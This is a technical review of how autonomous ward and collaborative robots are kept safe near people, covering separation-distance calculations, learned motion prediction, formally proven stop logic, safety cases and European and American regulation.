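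The team compared three ways of choosing new cases. Random sampling draws them evenly from the area around the error. Kernel density estimation favours combinations of factors that were common in the nearby training data. Explanation-guided sampling uses LIME to find the factors that most influenced the mistaken forecast and varies those the most. For example, if LIME gave robot speed a large weight and minimum fatigue a small one, the new cases would cover a wide range of speeds and a narrow range of minimum fatigue values.

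In the experiment, the surrogate started with 500 training cases, and the mission had to succeed with probability above 0.9. The team made 100 adaptation requests, each from a situation that didn't meet this requirement, and half of the resulting changes still didn't meet it. Each repair added 50 new cases. One version of the experiment used a second learned model, trained on 1,000 cases, as the reference. The other used the statistical model checker itself.

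| Sampling method | Mean error reduction, learned reference | Mean error reduction, model checker | Rise in success rate, learned reference | Rise in success rate, model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.65% | 15.81% | 6.67 points | 10.0 points |
| Kernel density | 8.70% | 17.13% | 6.83 points | 10.33 points |
| Explanation-guided | 9.43% | 20.91% | 7.17 points | 11.33 points |

The error reductions are relative, so a cut of 20.91% would reduce an error of 10 percentage points to about 8. The success rate is the share of the 100 requests that met the requirement. At best, about 61 requests met it, up from 50, and about 39 changes still failed. The paper gives the average rise with the model checker as 10.88 points, but its three results average 10.55.

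The sampling method matters less than having a good reference. With the learned reference, the differences between methods were not statistically significant. With the model checker, explanation-guided sampling differed significantly from the other two. Benecchi and colleagues call the effect sizes negligible, although their own thresholds class them as small. The effect-size measure is the probability that one method beats another in a random pairing. Taken literally, the printed value of 0.38 means random sampling beats explanation-guided sampling in 62% of pairings, even though random sampling has the lower mean. A hospital could reasonably start with random sampling, which is the easiest to build.

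Choosing the new cases took about a second using explanations and a thousandth of a second at random. Most of the time went on verification, which averaged 16.45 seconds per case. That is far below the 16 to 59 minutes per estimate in the group's earlier hospital study, and only part of the difference comes from using a computer with four times as many cores. At this speed, labelling 50 cases one after another takes almost 14 minutes, longer than the longest mission time limit the group considered. Benecchi and colleagues suggest that a repaired predictor could help during the same mission, but without parallel computing it would usually be ready only for the next one.

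The evaluation reused the same 100 requests after the repair. It shows that extra training near known errors helps with those errors, but not whether forecasts for other cases improved or got worse. Before replacing a working predictor, a hospital should test the new version on cases that were not used in the repair.

The method also cannot detect when the surrogate wrongly forecasts success, because it verifies only the settings that the planner proposes, and the planner acts only when the surrogate predicts trouble. These missed failures therefore never lead to a repair. Verifying a random sample of the missions without warnings would catch some of them.

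Benecchi and colleagues assume that the reference model is accurate enough to stand in for the real system. They suggest keeping it up to date with a digital shadow, but they don't test what happens when it is wrong. Each repair would then make the surrogate better at reproducing the reference model's mistakes. If the simulated patients recover from fatigue faster than the ward's real ones, the surrogate will also learn to predict overly fast recoveries, even as its measured error falls.

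Only finished missions can show whether the forecasts match real outcomes. Suppose 100 missions had a forecast close to 90% and 78 succeeded. If the forecasts were accurate, we would expect about 90 successes, with a standard deviation of 3, so a shortfall of 12 is very unlikely to be chance. If the reference model also puts those missions at 90%, retraining the surrogate on more of that model's outputs won't help, and the developers need to correct the model of the patients first.

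## Protective functions that slow or stop a robot near a person

The protective functions that keep a robot from injuring people check many times a second whether the robot is far enough from the person to stop safely. They do not need a mission forecast to do this.

### Two methods in one standard

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the robot itself. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the whole application, which includes the robot's tool, workpieces, program and surrounding equipment. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be safe for collaboration, since even a gentle arm is dangerous when it holds a knife.

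Both parts cover two methods for robots that move by themselves near people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops early enough to avoid touching anyone. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them.

ISO detailed both methods in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces how Part 2 of ISO 10218 took up its content. The 2011 edition of Part 2 had only listed the methods. The 2025 edition includes the calculation of the separation distance in Annex L, which is binding. Annex M, which gives force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, is only informative, but the main text refers to it and requires developers to measure contact forces. The column headings in the paper's table on ISO/TS 15066 appear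 to be wrong. The column headed "ISO 10218-2:2011" lists clauses of the technical specification, and the next one lists clauses of the 2025 standard.

Part 2 does not cover the ward robot because ISO excludes healthcare, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of robots moving on mobile platforms. A hospital can still use the calculations, whatever its legal duties. But the standard is written for settings where everyone near the robot is a working adult, and a bump that startles a factory worker could knock over an unsteady patient.

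### The protective separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before it collides with a person. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

Sₕ is how far the person travels before the robot has stopped. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and Sₛ is its stopping distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

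Suppose a person approaches a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop at constant deceleration.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.640 |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.050 |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.5 × 0.3 / 2 | 0.075 |
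| Allowance for intrusion | | 0.200 |
| Allowance for measurement error | | 0.100 |
| Total | | 1.065 |

The person's movement accounts for most of this distance, so slowing the robot reduces it only slightly. At the ward robot's speed of 0.26 metres per second, with the same reaction and stopping times, the distance is still about a metre. A robot that had to keep this distance could hardly guide a patient who walked close behind it.

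Lowering the person's assumed approach speed in the monitor to 0.8 metres per second would cut the distance to 0.745 metres. If a motion prediction could justify that assumption, the robot could keep working with people 32 centimetres closer.

If the prediction is wrong and the person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the missing 32 centimetres exceed the two allowances combined. In the worst case, when the intrusion and the measurement error use up their allowances, the person reaches the robot after about 0.22 seconds, while it is still moving at about 0.3 metres per second, or 60% of its original speed.

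Many robot cells use a simpler rule than continuously recalculating the distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the protective field and runs at full speed when both fields are clear. When someone is only in the warning field, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the protective field. If the fields end at 1.1 and 2.1 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.6 metres away, although the formula above would allow full speed at that distance.

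The system in that work tracks people with cameras, maps where they spend their time and proposes new fields. The map can show that a field wastes space or slows the robot too often. However, someone may still step into an area that has been empty so far, so the fields still have to respect the calculated distance.

### What measuring the person's movement gains

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, tested how much a robot gains when it stops assuming that the person is always approaching at 1.6 metres per second. Their controller measures the person's speed and acceleration and predicts the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked now. The margin h is that predicted gap minus the required minimum, which the team set at 0.25 metres. The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

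rate of change of h ≥ −γh

With the team's γ of 9.65 per second, a margin of 10 centimetres may shrink by at most 97 centimetres per second, and a margin of 1 centimetre by at most 9.7. The limit tightens as the person gets closer, so in theory the margin never drops below zero.

The team ran three controllers in simulation for 15,000 seconds each, using the same recording of a person's movements. The baseline, which assumed the person was always approaching at 1.6 metres per second, completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. The team's main controller completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the planned path points. A third controller, which could swerve freely, completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of the points and sometimes swerved into the operator's workspace.

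In a test with a real robot arm and live tracking, the margin sometimes fell below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person. The person had approached faster than the controller estimated, and the arm couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance to allow for this. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" therefore holds only if the person moves as predicted and the arm can carry out the command in time. The simulation also used a recording of a person, who couldn't react to the robot the way a real operator would.

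### Limiting the force of contact

When a task requires contact or makes it unavoidable, the developer has to know which part of the body the robot could hit and whether that part could move away. Hartmann and colleagues describe two kinds of contact in the standard. In transient contact, the robot bumps a body part that can recoil. In quasi-static contact, it traps the body part, for example by pressing a hand against a table.

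A robot that has no information about where people are must always obey the strictest speed limit for any collision possible at its workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes the usual solution as a constant speed that meets this limit. Its framework instead locates people with learned image recognition and lets the robot speed up when every part of their bodies is far enough away.

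*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) presents a framework that limits the robot's kinetic energy, ½mv². A moving part with an effective mass of 10 kilograms carries 0.31 joules at 0.25 metres per second and 1.25 joules at 0.5. Doubling the speed quadruples the energy, so slowing down reduces the energy by a much larger factor than it reduces the required separation distance.

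The team criticises two simple rules in the final draft of the 2025 standard. The first estimates the effective mass in an impact as half the robot's total mass, but effective mass depends on the arm's position and the direction of the blow. The second treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed, and the rule covers only blunt shapes. Measuring the forces on the actual robot is therefore safer than relying on its speed.

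A robot that detects collisions from its motor currents and then stops still needs these limits. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which this reaction came too late to reduce the first peak of force much. The reaction does help release someone the robot has trapped.

### Bounding everywhere a person could reach

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich applies reachability analysis, introduced earlier, to people near a robot arm. This is called set-based prediction. The robot may carry out a movement only if it can still stop safely.

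The software, SARA shield, repeats the same steps in every control cycle:

1. It plans the next short piece of the robot's movement and adds a braking movement that ends in a complete stop.
2. It calculates the space that each robot link could occupy during this combined movement.
3. It calculates the space that each part of the person's body could occupy in the same time, if it moved at up to 1.6 metres per second in any direction. This space also allows for measurement errors and delays.
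4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise, it follows the braking movement from the last plan that passed the check.

The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe, and every plan it accepts ends with a stop that the software has already checked. If a new plan fails, the robot can still use the previous stop.

This check can permit movements that a single separation distance would forbid. Suppose a tracked hand is 0.8 metres from an arm that is moving sideways and will stop within 0.4 seconds. In that time the hand can travel 0.64 metres, or 0.69 metres with 5 centimetres added for measurement error. If the arm never comes within 0.75 metres of the hand's current position, the two can't meet. The separation distance formula, which requires 1.065 metres, would have stopped the robot because it is based on the robot moving straight at the person.

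The 2024 version also permits contact below an energy limit. It applies the stricter limit for trapping unless it can rule trapping out, for example when the gap between the robot and a wall is wider than the body part or when the whole link is moving away from the wall. The difference matters because, in the experiments that Thumm and colleagues cite, serious skin injuries began at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in trapping.

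The guarantee assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second and, in the version that permits contact, that nobody actively moves into a harmful collision. These assumptions could easily fail on a ward, where a patient who stumbles and falls against the robot could violate both. The assumed maximum speed is also open to argument. In later work, the group cites the same standard, ISO 13855, for a limit of 2 metres per second, which would raise the separation distance in the worked example from 1.065 to 1.225 metres.

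### Predicting where a person will probably go

A learned predictor instead estimates the person's most likely movement. *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human–Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT\** (Murugesan, Mathiazhagan and colleagues, 2025) used one to plan paths for a simulated robot arm. A camera tracks 15 points on a person's body, and a neural network uses three seconds of movement to predict the next second. The software then adds up a risk score for places where the arm would come close to the predicted body. If the total exceeds 20, the arm pauses and a planner looks for another path.

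The total depends on how many points the software checks along the arm, so a score of 20 doesn't correspond to any particular distance. Anyone who copies the method has to set a new threshold for their own robot.

The team tested the robot with a person standing nearby, walking past or partly hidden from the camera. The simulated arm never came closer to the person than 27.5 centimetres. The paper gives the number of trials as 50 in one passage, but as 60 in the description of the set-up and the results table. Even with 60 trials, an arm that touches the person in almost 5% of trials on average would have a 5% chance of making no contact.

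Murugesan and colleagues also report that the system replanned in 100% of the cases where it should have. They count only the cases in which the network predicted an intrusion, so the figure shows that the planner responded to the predictions. It doesn't measure how often a person entered the arm's path without the network predicting it.

Finding a new path took between 0.1 and 2 seconds, but the network could predict only 1 second ahead. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in 2 seconds. The pause limits the danger, but a new path can be out of date before the arm starts to follow it.

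Likely paths are still useful for planning. A robot that expects someone to reach for the left-hand tray can start with the right-hand one and avoid a stop. If the person reaches for the right-hand tray instead, a set-based check should stop the robot, delaying it by a few seconds.

### Making the sets smaller with learned predictions

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. Its network predicts where each of 13 joints will be over the next 0.4 seconds and how uncertain each prediction is. The software draws a sphere around each predicted position and gives SARA shield these spheres instead of the sets based on top speed.

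The team sets the size of the spheres by conformal prediction. It runs the network on recordings held out from training, divides each actual error by the network's predicted uncertainty, and finds the value that 99.99% of these ratios don't exceed. If that value is 6 and the network predicts an uncertainty of 2 centimetres, the sphere has a radius of 12 centimetres. The 99.99% figure holds for new movements only if they resemble the recorded ones, so a separate detector looks for unfamiliar images and movements.

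The team estimated the rate of dangerous failures by multiplying three numbers: the checks per hour, the chance that a joint leaves its sphere, and the chance that this leads to an undetected collision. A check runs every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. To estimate the last number, the software placed the failed predictions at random positions around a simulated robot 265 billion times and found four collisions.

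| How the software bounds the person | Typical volume (m³) | Joint positions outside the bound, per million | Dangerous failures per hour, upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed of 2 m/s | 0.686 | 5 | 0.00000016 |
| Learned, calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 160 | 0.00000095 |
| Learned, one calibration for the whole prediction | 0.413 | 1 | 0.00000002 |
| Learned, not calibrated | 0.011 | 6,800 | 0.016 |

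Calibration makes the biggest difference. It lowers the upper estimate of dangerous failures from one every 62 hours to one in about 120 years of continuous operation. The sets calibrated for each joint are 7.6 times smaller than those based on top speed, but their upper estimate of dangerous failures is about six times higher. They also fell slightly short of their 99.99% target, which allows 100 misses per million.

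The estimated failure rate is just below one per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, which developers of collaborative applications commonly aim for. Thumm and colleagues state that meeting this limit is necessary but not sufficient. The level also requires suitable hardware, and their system has no backup if its single processing channel fails.

The test data are a more serious weakness. All the test movements came from one person, and the 265 billion placements reused 436 failed predictions. The team also removed every movement faster than 2 metres per second, so the estimate doesn't cover someone who lunges or falls. In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour, whereas a robot that escorts patients is near them most of the time. A hospital would need recordings of many patients, including some who use walking frames, before it could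 use such an estimate.

### Proving the decision rule

Even with good measurements, a programming mistake could make the robot carry on when it should stop. *LeanSafeHRC*, the assembly monitor mentioned earlier, addresses this risk. It is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs about programs.

The monitor first sets the level to "safe", "warning" or "danger" based on the distance to the person. Other measurements can then raise the level but never lower it. Excessive speed raises it to at least "warning", excessive force raises it to at least "danger", and an emergency signal always sets it to "emergency". Each level permits certain actions.

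| Risk level | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

Three theorems prove that, for every possible combination of measurements and settings, the monitor never picks a forbidden action, lets the robot continue unchanged only when the level is "safe", and always picks the mildest permitted action. Testing can't establish this, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. The paper's seven example situations, from an empty workspace to an emergency signal, illustrate the rules but add little to the proofs.

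The theorems are simple, and an engineer could check most of them by reading the table. The proofs are most useful when someone later changes the program, because a proof will fail if the change breaks a rule.

### Generating the controller

Developers can also use software to construct the rules. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020), Gleirscher and Calinescu start from a model of the manufacturing process, a risk analysis and the relevant regulations. Their tools search the possible controllers for one that meets the safety requirements and performs best on other criteria, such as productivity. This controller detects hazards, brings the process to a safe state and, in some circumstances, lets work resume.

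Suppose a person walks up to a robot that is welding (the figures here are invented). Slowing down delays the work by 5 seconds and leaves a one-in-10,000 chance of injury. Stopping delays it by 20 seconds and leaves a one-in-a-million chance. If the chance of injury must be at most one in 100,000, the software has to stop the robot. If the developers add a third option, switching off the welding torch and slowing down, which delays the work by 8 seconds and leaves a one-in-200,000 chance, the software will choose that instead. With dozens of hazards and actions, people would find it hard to compare the combinations by hand.

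A generated controller is only as reliable as the probabilities in its model. If the real chance of injury in the third option were one in 50,000, the controller would violate the requirement even though it had passed the software's verification.

### What the proofs leave out

The proofs in *LeanSafeHRC* start from the numbers that the monitor receives and do not establish that those numbers are accurate. If a sensor reports 1.5 metres when the person is 0.9 metres away, the monitor applies its rules correctly but uses the wrong distance. Missing data can be just as dangerous. A camera that loses sight of someone behind a trolley might report that nobody is present, and the monitor would then treat the workspace as safe.

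The proofs also don't show that the thresholds are sensible. They would still hold if someone set the stopping threshold to 1 centimetre. Whoever installs the system has to choose the thresholds, and the separation formula shows how easy it is to choose badly.

Suppose the developers set the stopping threshold to 1.065 metres, from the worked example, and the warning threshold to 1.5 metres. The robot should move at no more than 0.5 metres per second, but a fault lets it reach 1.0. At that speed, with the same deceleration, it needs 0.6 seconds to stop, and the required separation distance grows to 1.82 metres. A person 1.2 metres away is therefore too close. The monitor rates this as "warning" because the person is beyond the stopping threshold and excessive speed cannot raise the level any higher. It therefore only commands the robot to slow down, and all three theorems still hold even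 though the person is too close. To prevent this, the developers could recalculate the stopping threshold from the robot's current speed or treat excessive speed near a person as "danger", and then prove the revised rules.

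## What a forecasting monitor can contribute to a safety case

Before a hospital uses the ward robot among patients, someone has to show that it is safe enough, usually with a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a safety case for a robot that escorts adults along a level corridor does not cover using it in the children's ward.

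### A small case for the ward robot

The case starts from the claim that the robot will not seriously injure anyone by running into them while it escorts patients on this ward at up to 0.26 metres per second. The argument divides this claim into smaller, testable ones. Each needs evidence and rests on at least one assumption.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone in the robot's path | Tests with people of different heights, wheelchairs and drip stands | Nobody is lying below the scanner's beam |
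| The robot stops before it reaches them | Measured stopping distances and a proof of the stop logic | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second |
| Bumping into the stationary robot causes no serious injury | Inspection of its edges and a tipping test | Patients don't lean on it |

The layout lets a critic challenge the case line by line. A patient who has fainted may be lying below the beam of a scanner at knee height, so the first assumption fails when the patient is most helpless. The developers would need another sensor near the floor, or a bumper that stops the robot on contact. The last assumption is also doubtful, because an unsteady patient will grab whatever is nearest. The top claim leaves out injuries that don't involve a collision, such as a fall from exhaustion during a long escort, and these need a separate claim.

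### Where a forecast could enter

A forecast needs the least evidence when it serves only as operational advice. For example, the monitor predicts that a mission will run late, and a nurse goes to help. If the forecast is wrong, the nurse wastes a trip or the patient waits. Nothing in the table depends on the forecast, so its errors can't weaken the argument about collisions. The hospital still has to show that the forecasts are accurate enough to be useful and don't distract staff from the patient.

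The monitor could also supply evidence that the assumptions in the table still hold. It already tracks the people near the robot, so it can log how fast they approach. Suppose it records 2,000 escorts and nobody exceeds 1.6 metres per second. When an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n, which here is 0.15%. On a ward with 20 escorts a day, or 7,300 a year, that limit corresponds to about 11 fast approaches a year, even though the log contains none. A single confirmed approach above 1.6 metres per second is enough to reopen the safety case.

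Using a forecasting monitor as part of a safety case requires more proof than using it to give advice. Its sensors have to be independent of the sensors it checks, and it has to detect a broken assumption soon enough for someone to act.

The forecast becomes a safety function once an error in it could injure someone. For example, if the developers let the robot stay closer to the patient whenever the monitor predicts that the patient will walk straight on, the claim that the robot can stop in time depends on that prediction. The developers then have to show how often the prediction is dangerously wrong and that the hardware is reliable enough. In some cases, they also have to show that an independent body has checked the forecasting function.

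A forecast used as advice can become a safety function without any change to the software. If the ward stops sending nurses on escorts because it relies on the monitor to warn of exhaustion, the patient's protection against a fall depends on that warning.

### Why a few per cent of errors is too many

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades safety functions into performance levels by how often they fail dangerously.

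| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit expressed in years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | One in about 1 year |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | One in about 11 years |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | One in about 38 years |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | One in about 114 years |
| e | Below 0.0000001 | One in about 1,140 years |

The developer works out the required level from how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. Developers of collaborative applications usually aim for level d.

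Now suppose a learned predictor replaces the robot's protective stop and recognises 95% of dangerous approaches. If somebody gets in the way ten times an hour, the predictor misses

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

approaches an hour, which is 500,000 times the limit for level d. Most misses would do no harm, because people step aside. But even if only one miss in 1,000 led to an injury, the rate would still be 500 times too high.

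To meet the limit at ten approaches an hour, the predictor could miss no more than one in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 30 million approaches without a miss, or about 340 years of operation. Testing a much better predictor would be just as difficult, because the tests have to be long enough to reveal very rare errors.

A conventional protective stop achieves its low failure rate through its design, which typically has two channels, either of which can stop the robot. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and a self-test finds the failure within an hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If 1% of failures affect both channels at once, for instance because water gets into the cabinet, the rate rises to about once in a million hours, and nearly all double failures come from shared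 causes.

Two neural networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistakes. If no recording shows a patient with a walking frame, both may misjudge such a patient at every check. The failure rates in the table also describe mainly random hardware faults. ISO 13849-1 deals with software mistakes through rules on how developers specify, write and test the program. A learned predictor fits these rules badly because nobody specified the pattern it responds to.

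### A simple function that can always take over

Developers can use a complex function that they can't prove safe if a simple one can overrule it. Lui Sha and colleagues developed such a design, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple verified controller can bring the system to a safe state, and a switch transfers control to the simple controller when necessary. Runtime assurance is the broader name for such designs.

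The switch has to hand over control while the simple controller can still keep the robot safe. Suppose the ward robot is heading for a staircase at 0.26 metres per second. It measures its distance to the edge every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. It may travel 2.6 centimetres before the next measurement and another 6.8 while braking, so the brake has to take over at least 9.4 centimetres from the edge, plus an allowance for measurement error. If it does, a planner mistake cannot send the robot down the stairs. The proof covers only the sensor, the switch and the brake, so the developers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof.

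SARA shield applies the same principle to robots working with people by letting a robot arm move only while a verified stop remains available. The forecasting monitor belongs on the complex side. It may request a lower speed or a rest stop, but it must not cancel a protective stop, raise the speed limit or shrink the protected zone. It should also run on separate hardware so a slow forecast can't delay the brake.

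This arrangement slows the robot down, because the switch has to act on the worst case. In simulations by Parma and colleagues, for example, a robot got far less done when its controller did the same. Suppose the ward robot meets 12 people on a mission, stops needlessly for half of them and loses eight seconds each time. It loses 48 seconds in total, so a mission with 40 seconds to spare finishes late. A forecast can reduce these stops without controlling them, for example by prompting the robot to take a quieter corridor when visiting hours begin.

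Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a robot partway through a physical action can create new risks, and advises testing robots by withdrawing their authorization at random moments. A patient holding on to the ward robot could fall if it braked sharply. The safety case therefore needs a claim about the fallback too, with evidence to support it.

### Updating the case from operating data

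Engineers usually approve a safety case before the system starts work and revise it occasionally. In a dynamic assurance case, software uses operating data to recalculate confidence in some of its claims. If confidence falls below a set level, the hospital might restrict the robot to certain corridors until engineers find the reason.

The handover experiments by Webster and colleagues provide real robot data for a worked example, although the team did not use them this way. Take the claim that the robot completes at least 85% of handovers. Before any trial, treat every success rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule gives each rate a weight proportional to

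pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ

Confidence in the claim is the share of the total weight that lies above p = 0.85.

| Data | Successes | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15% |
| Handovers by the real robot | 88 of 100 | 77% |
| The same, plus 100 from the first simulator | 168 of 200 | 31% |
| The real handovers, plus 20 invented ones on a ward | 100 of 120 | 27% |

Giving simulated runs the same weight as real ones makes a fairly likely claim look unlikely, because the simulator produces unrealistic drops. Here the error is on the side of caution. Counting predictions from the same team's overoptimistic first formal model as trials would have made the claim look more likely than it should.

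In the last row, only 12 of the 20 new handovers succeed. Confidence in the claim drops well below one half, and the hospital learns this after 20 handovers instead of at an annual review. But the calculation still gives full weight to the old trials, in which trained volunteers took the objects. If those results don't apply to frail patients, only the new data count, and confidence is below 1%. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the old trials, and that decision can matter more than the calculation.

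This method works for claims about events that happen every day. It can't establish a rate of one dangerous failure in a million hours, because a hospital will never record enough operating hours.

### European law in December 2026

The Machinery Directive remains the main European law for such a robot until 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the same date in its account of the recent amendments.

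Under the new Regulation, software can be a safety component. Safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning are among the six categories that, according to the European Parliament, require third-party assessment. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that manufacturers can't declare conformity by themselves in these categories. They must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

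It is unclear whether this covers a predictor that developers train before the mission and then leave unchanged, like the Milan group's surrogate. The testing company Intertek (2025) notes that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" and argues that the term includes even these models. Intertek sells certification, however, so it benefits from a broad reading.

According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission's expert group approved the first four chapters of the official guide to the regulation on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The guide won't be binding in any case. A developer who wants a learned predictor to perform a safety function should plan for a third-party assessment.

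The Regulation also sets requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The Regulation forbids changes to any control system's settings or rules that could lead to a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Automatic retraining, like the surrogate repair described earlier, therefore looks acceptable for a predictor that only advises nurses but would be hard to justify for one that sets the robot's distance from a patient.

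The law also requires a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to tell its operators in a comprehensible way "what it is going to do and why". The requirement concerns the robot's planned actions, so a list of reasons why the mission may be late would not satisfy it. An explanation such as "I am stopping because the patient is tired" would come closer.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have added a parallel set of requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them and largely removed the overlap for machinery. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

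| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Its requirements for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and by this date the equivalent ones for machinery |

Medical devices have not moved in the same way, so the AI Act's requirements may still apply directly to a robot that its manufacturer sells for a medical purpose.

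The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A system now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A recital explains that a system meant only for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience has no safety function. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that such systems are exempt from the high-risk rules only if their failure poses no safety risk.

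A monitor that tells nurses which missions will be late would probably fall outside the definition, but one that checks the assumptions behind the protective stop could fall within it. The examples of safety functions in the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* include detecting situations that may lead to physical harm and supervising another system that performs a safety function. A monitor could therefore have a safety function without moving the robot. It would count as high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment.

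The provider determines the intended purpose, so the same software could be subject to different rules if one manufacturer advertised punctual missions and another advertised fewer falls. The part of the definition about failure limits this loophole. If a failure of the software would endanger patients, the manufacturer can't avoid the stricter rules by describing it as a scheduling aid.

### American rules, and robots that fall when the power goes off

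The corresponding American standard is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national adoption of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. It is voluntary and, like ISO 10218, doesn't directly cover the ward robot. Employers use it to show that they have dealt with known hazards. American federal law has no category like the EU's self-evolving safety component.

According to BSI, the British standards body, three existing standards leave a gap for robots that have to keep their balance. ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots with actively controlled stability, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, whether on legs, wheels or other supports, and so includes many humanoids. In June 2026 it was still a committee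 draft, so manufacturers did not yet have a finished standard to meet.

Hospitals may not benefit much from the standard even when it is finished. The related draft ISO 26058-1 defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts public access. A corridor full of visitors would not qualify, though a locked equipment store might.

For an ordinary robot arm with brakes, cutting the power is a sensible way to stop. A humanoid may collapse. Treat one as a weight on top of a rigid rod 1 metre long, free to tip at the floor. Its lean then grows roughly as

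θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/L))

where θ₀ is the lean when the power goes off, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the rod. From a lean of 2 degrees, it reaches 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. Anyone within reach of the falling robot is in danger, although it has stopped walking.

A safer response is to crouch or sit down under control, but this needs working motors, balance sensors and software, so the fallback is no longer simple and a Simplex design becomes much harder to prove. A monitor that predicts a loss of balance early could give the robot time to sit down, but its prediction would then be part of a safety function and need the proof required for one. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on physical safety dominates and that standards are adapting more slowly than the technology is developing.

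### Do forecasts make people safer?

Supporters of forecasting argue that a reactive stop comes too late for some hazards. On the ward, a protective stop can keep the robot from hitting a patient, but it can't keep an exhausted patient from fainting. A forecast made two minutes earlier could give a nurse time to bring a wheelchair. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, makes the related argument that a robot which has to rely on collision avoidance went wrong earlier in its decisions. This opinion relies heavily on one supplier to the industry and isn't supported by measurements.

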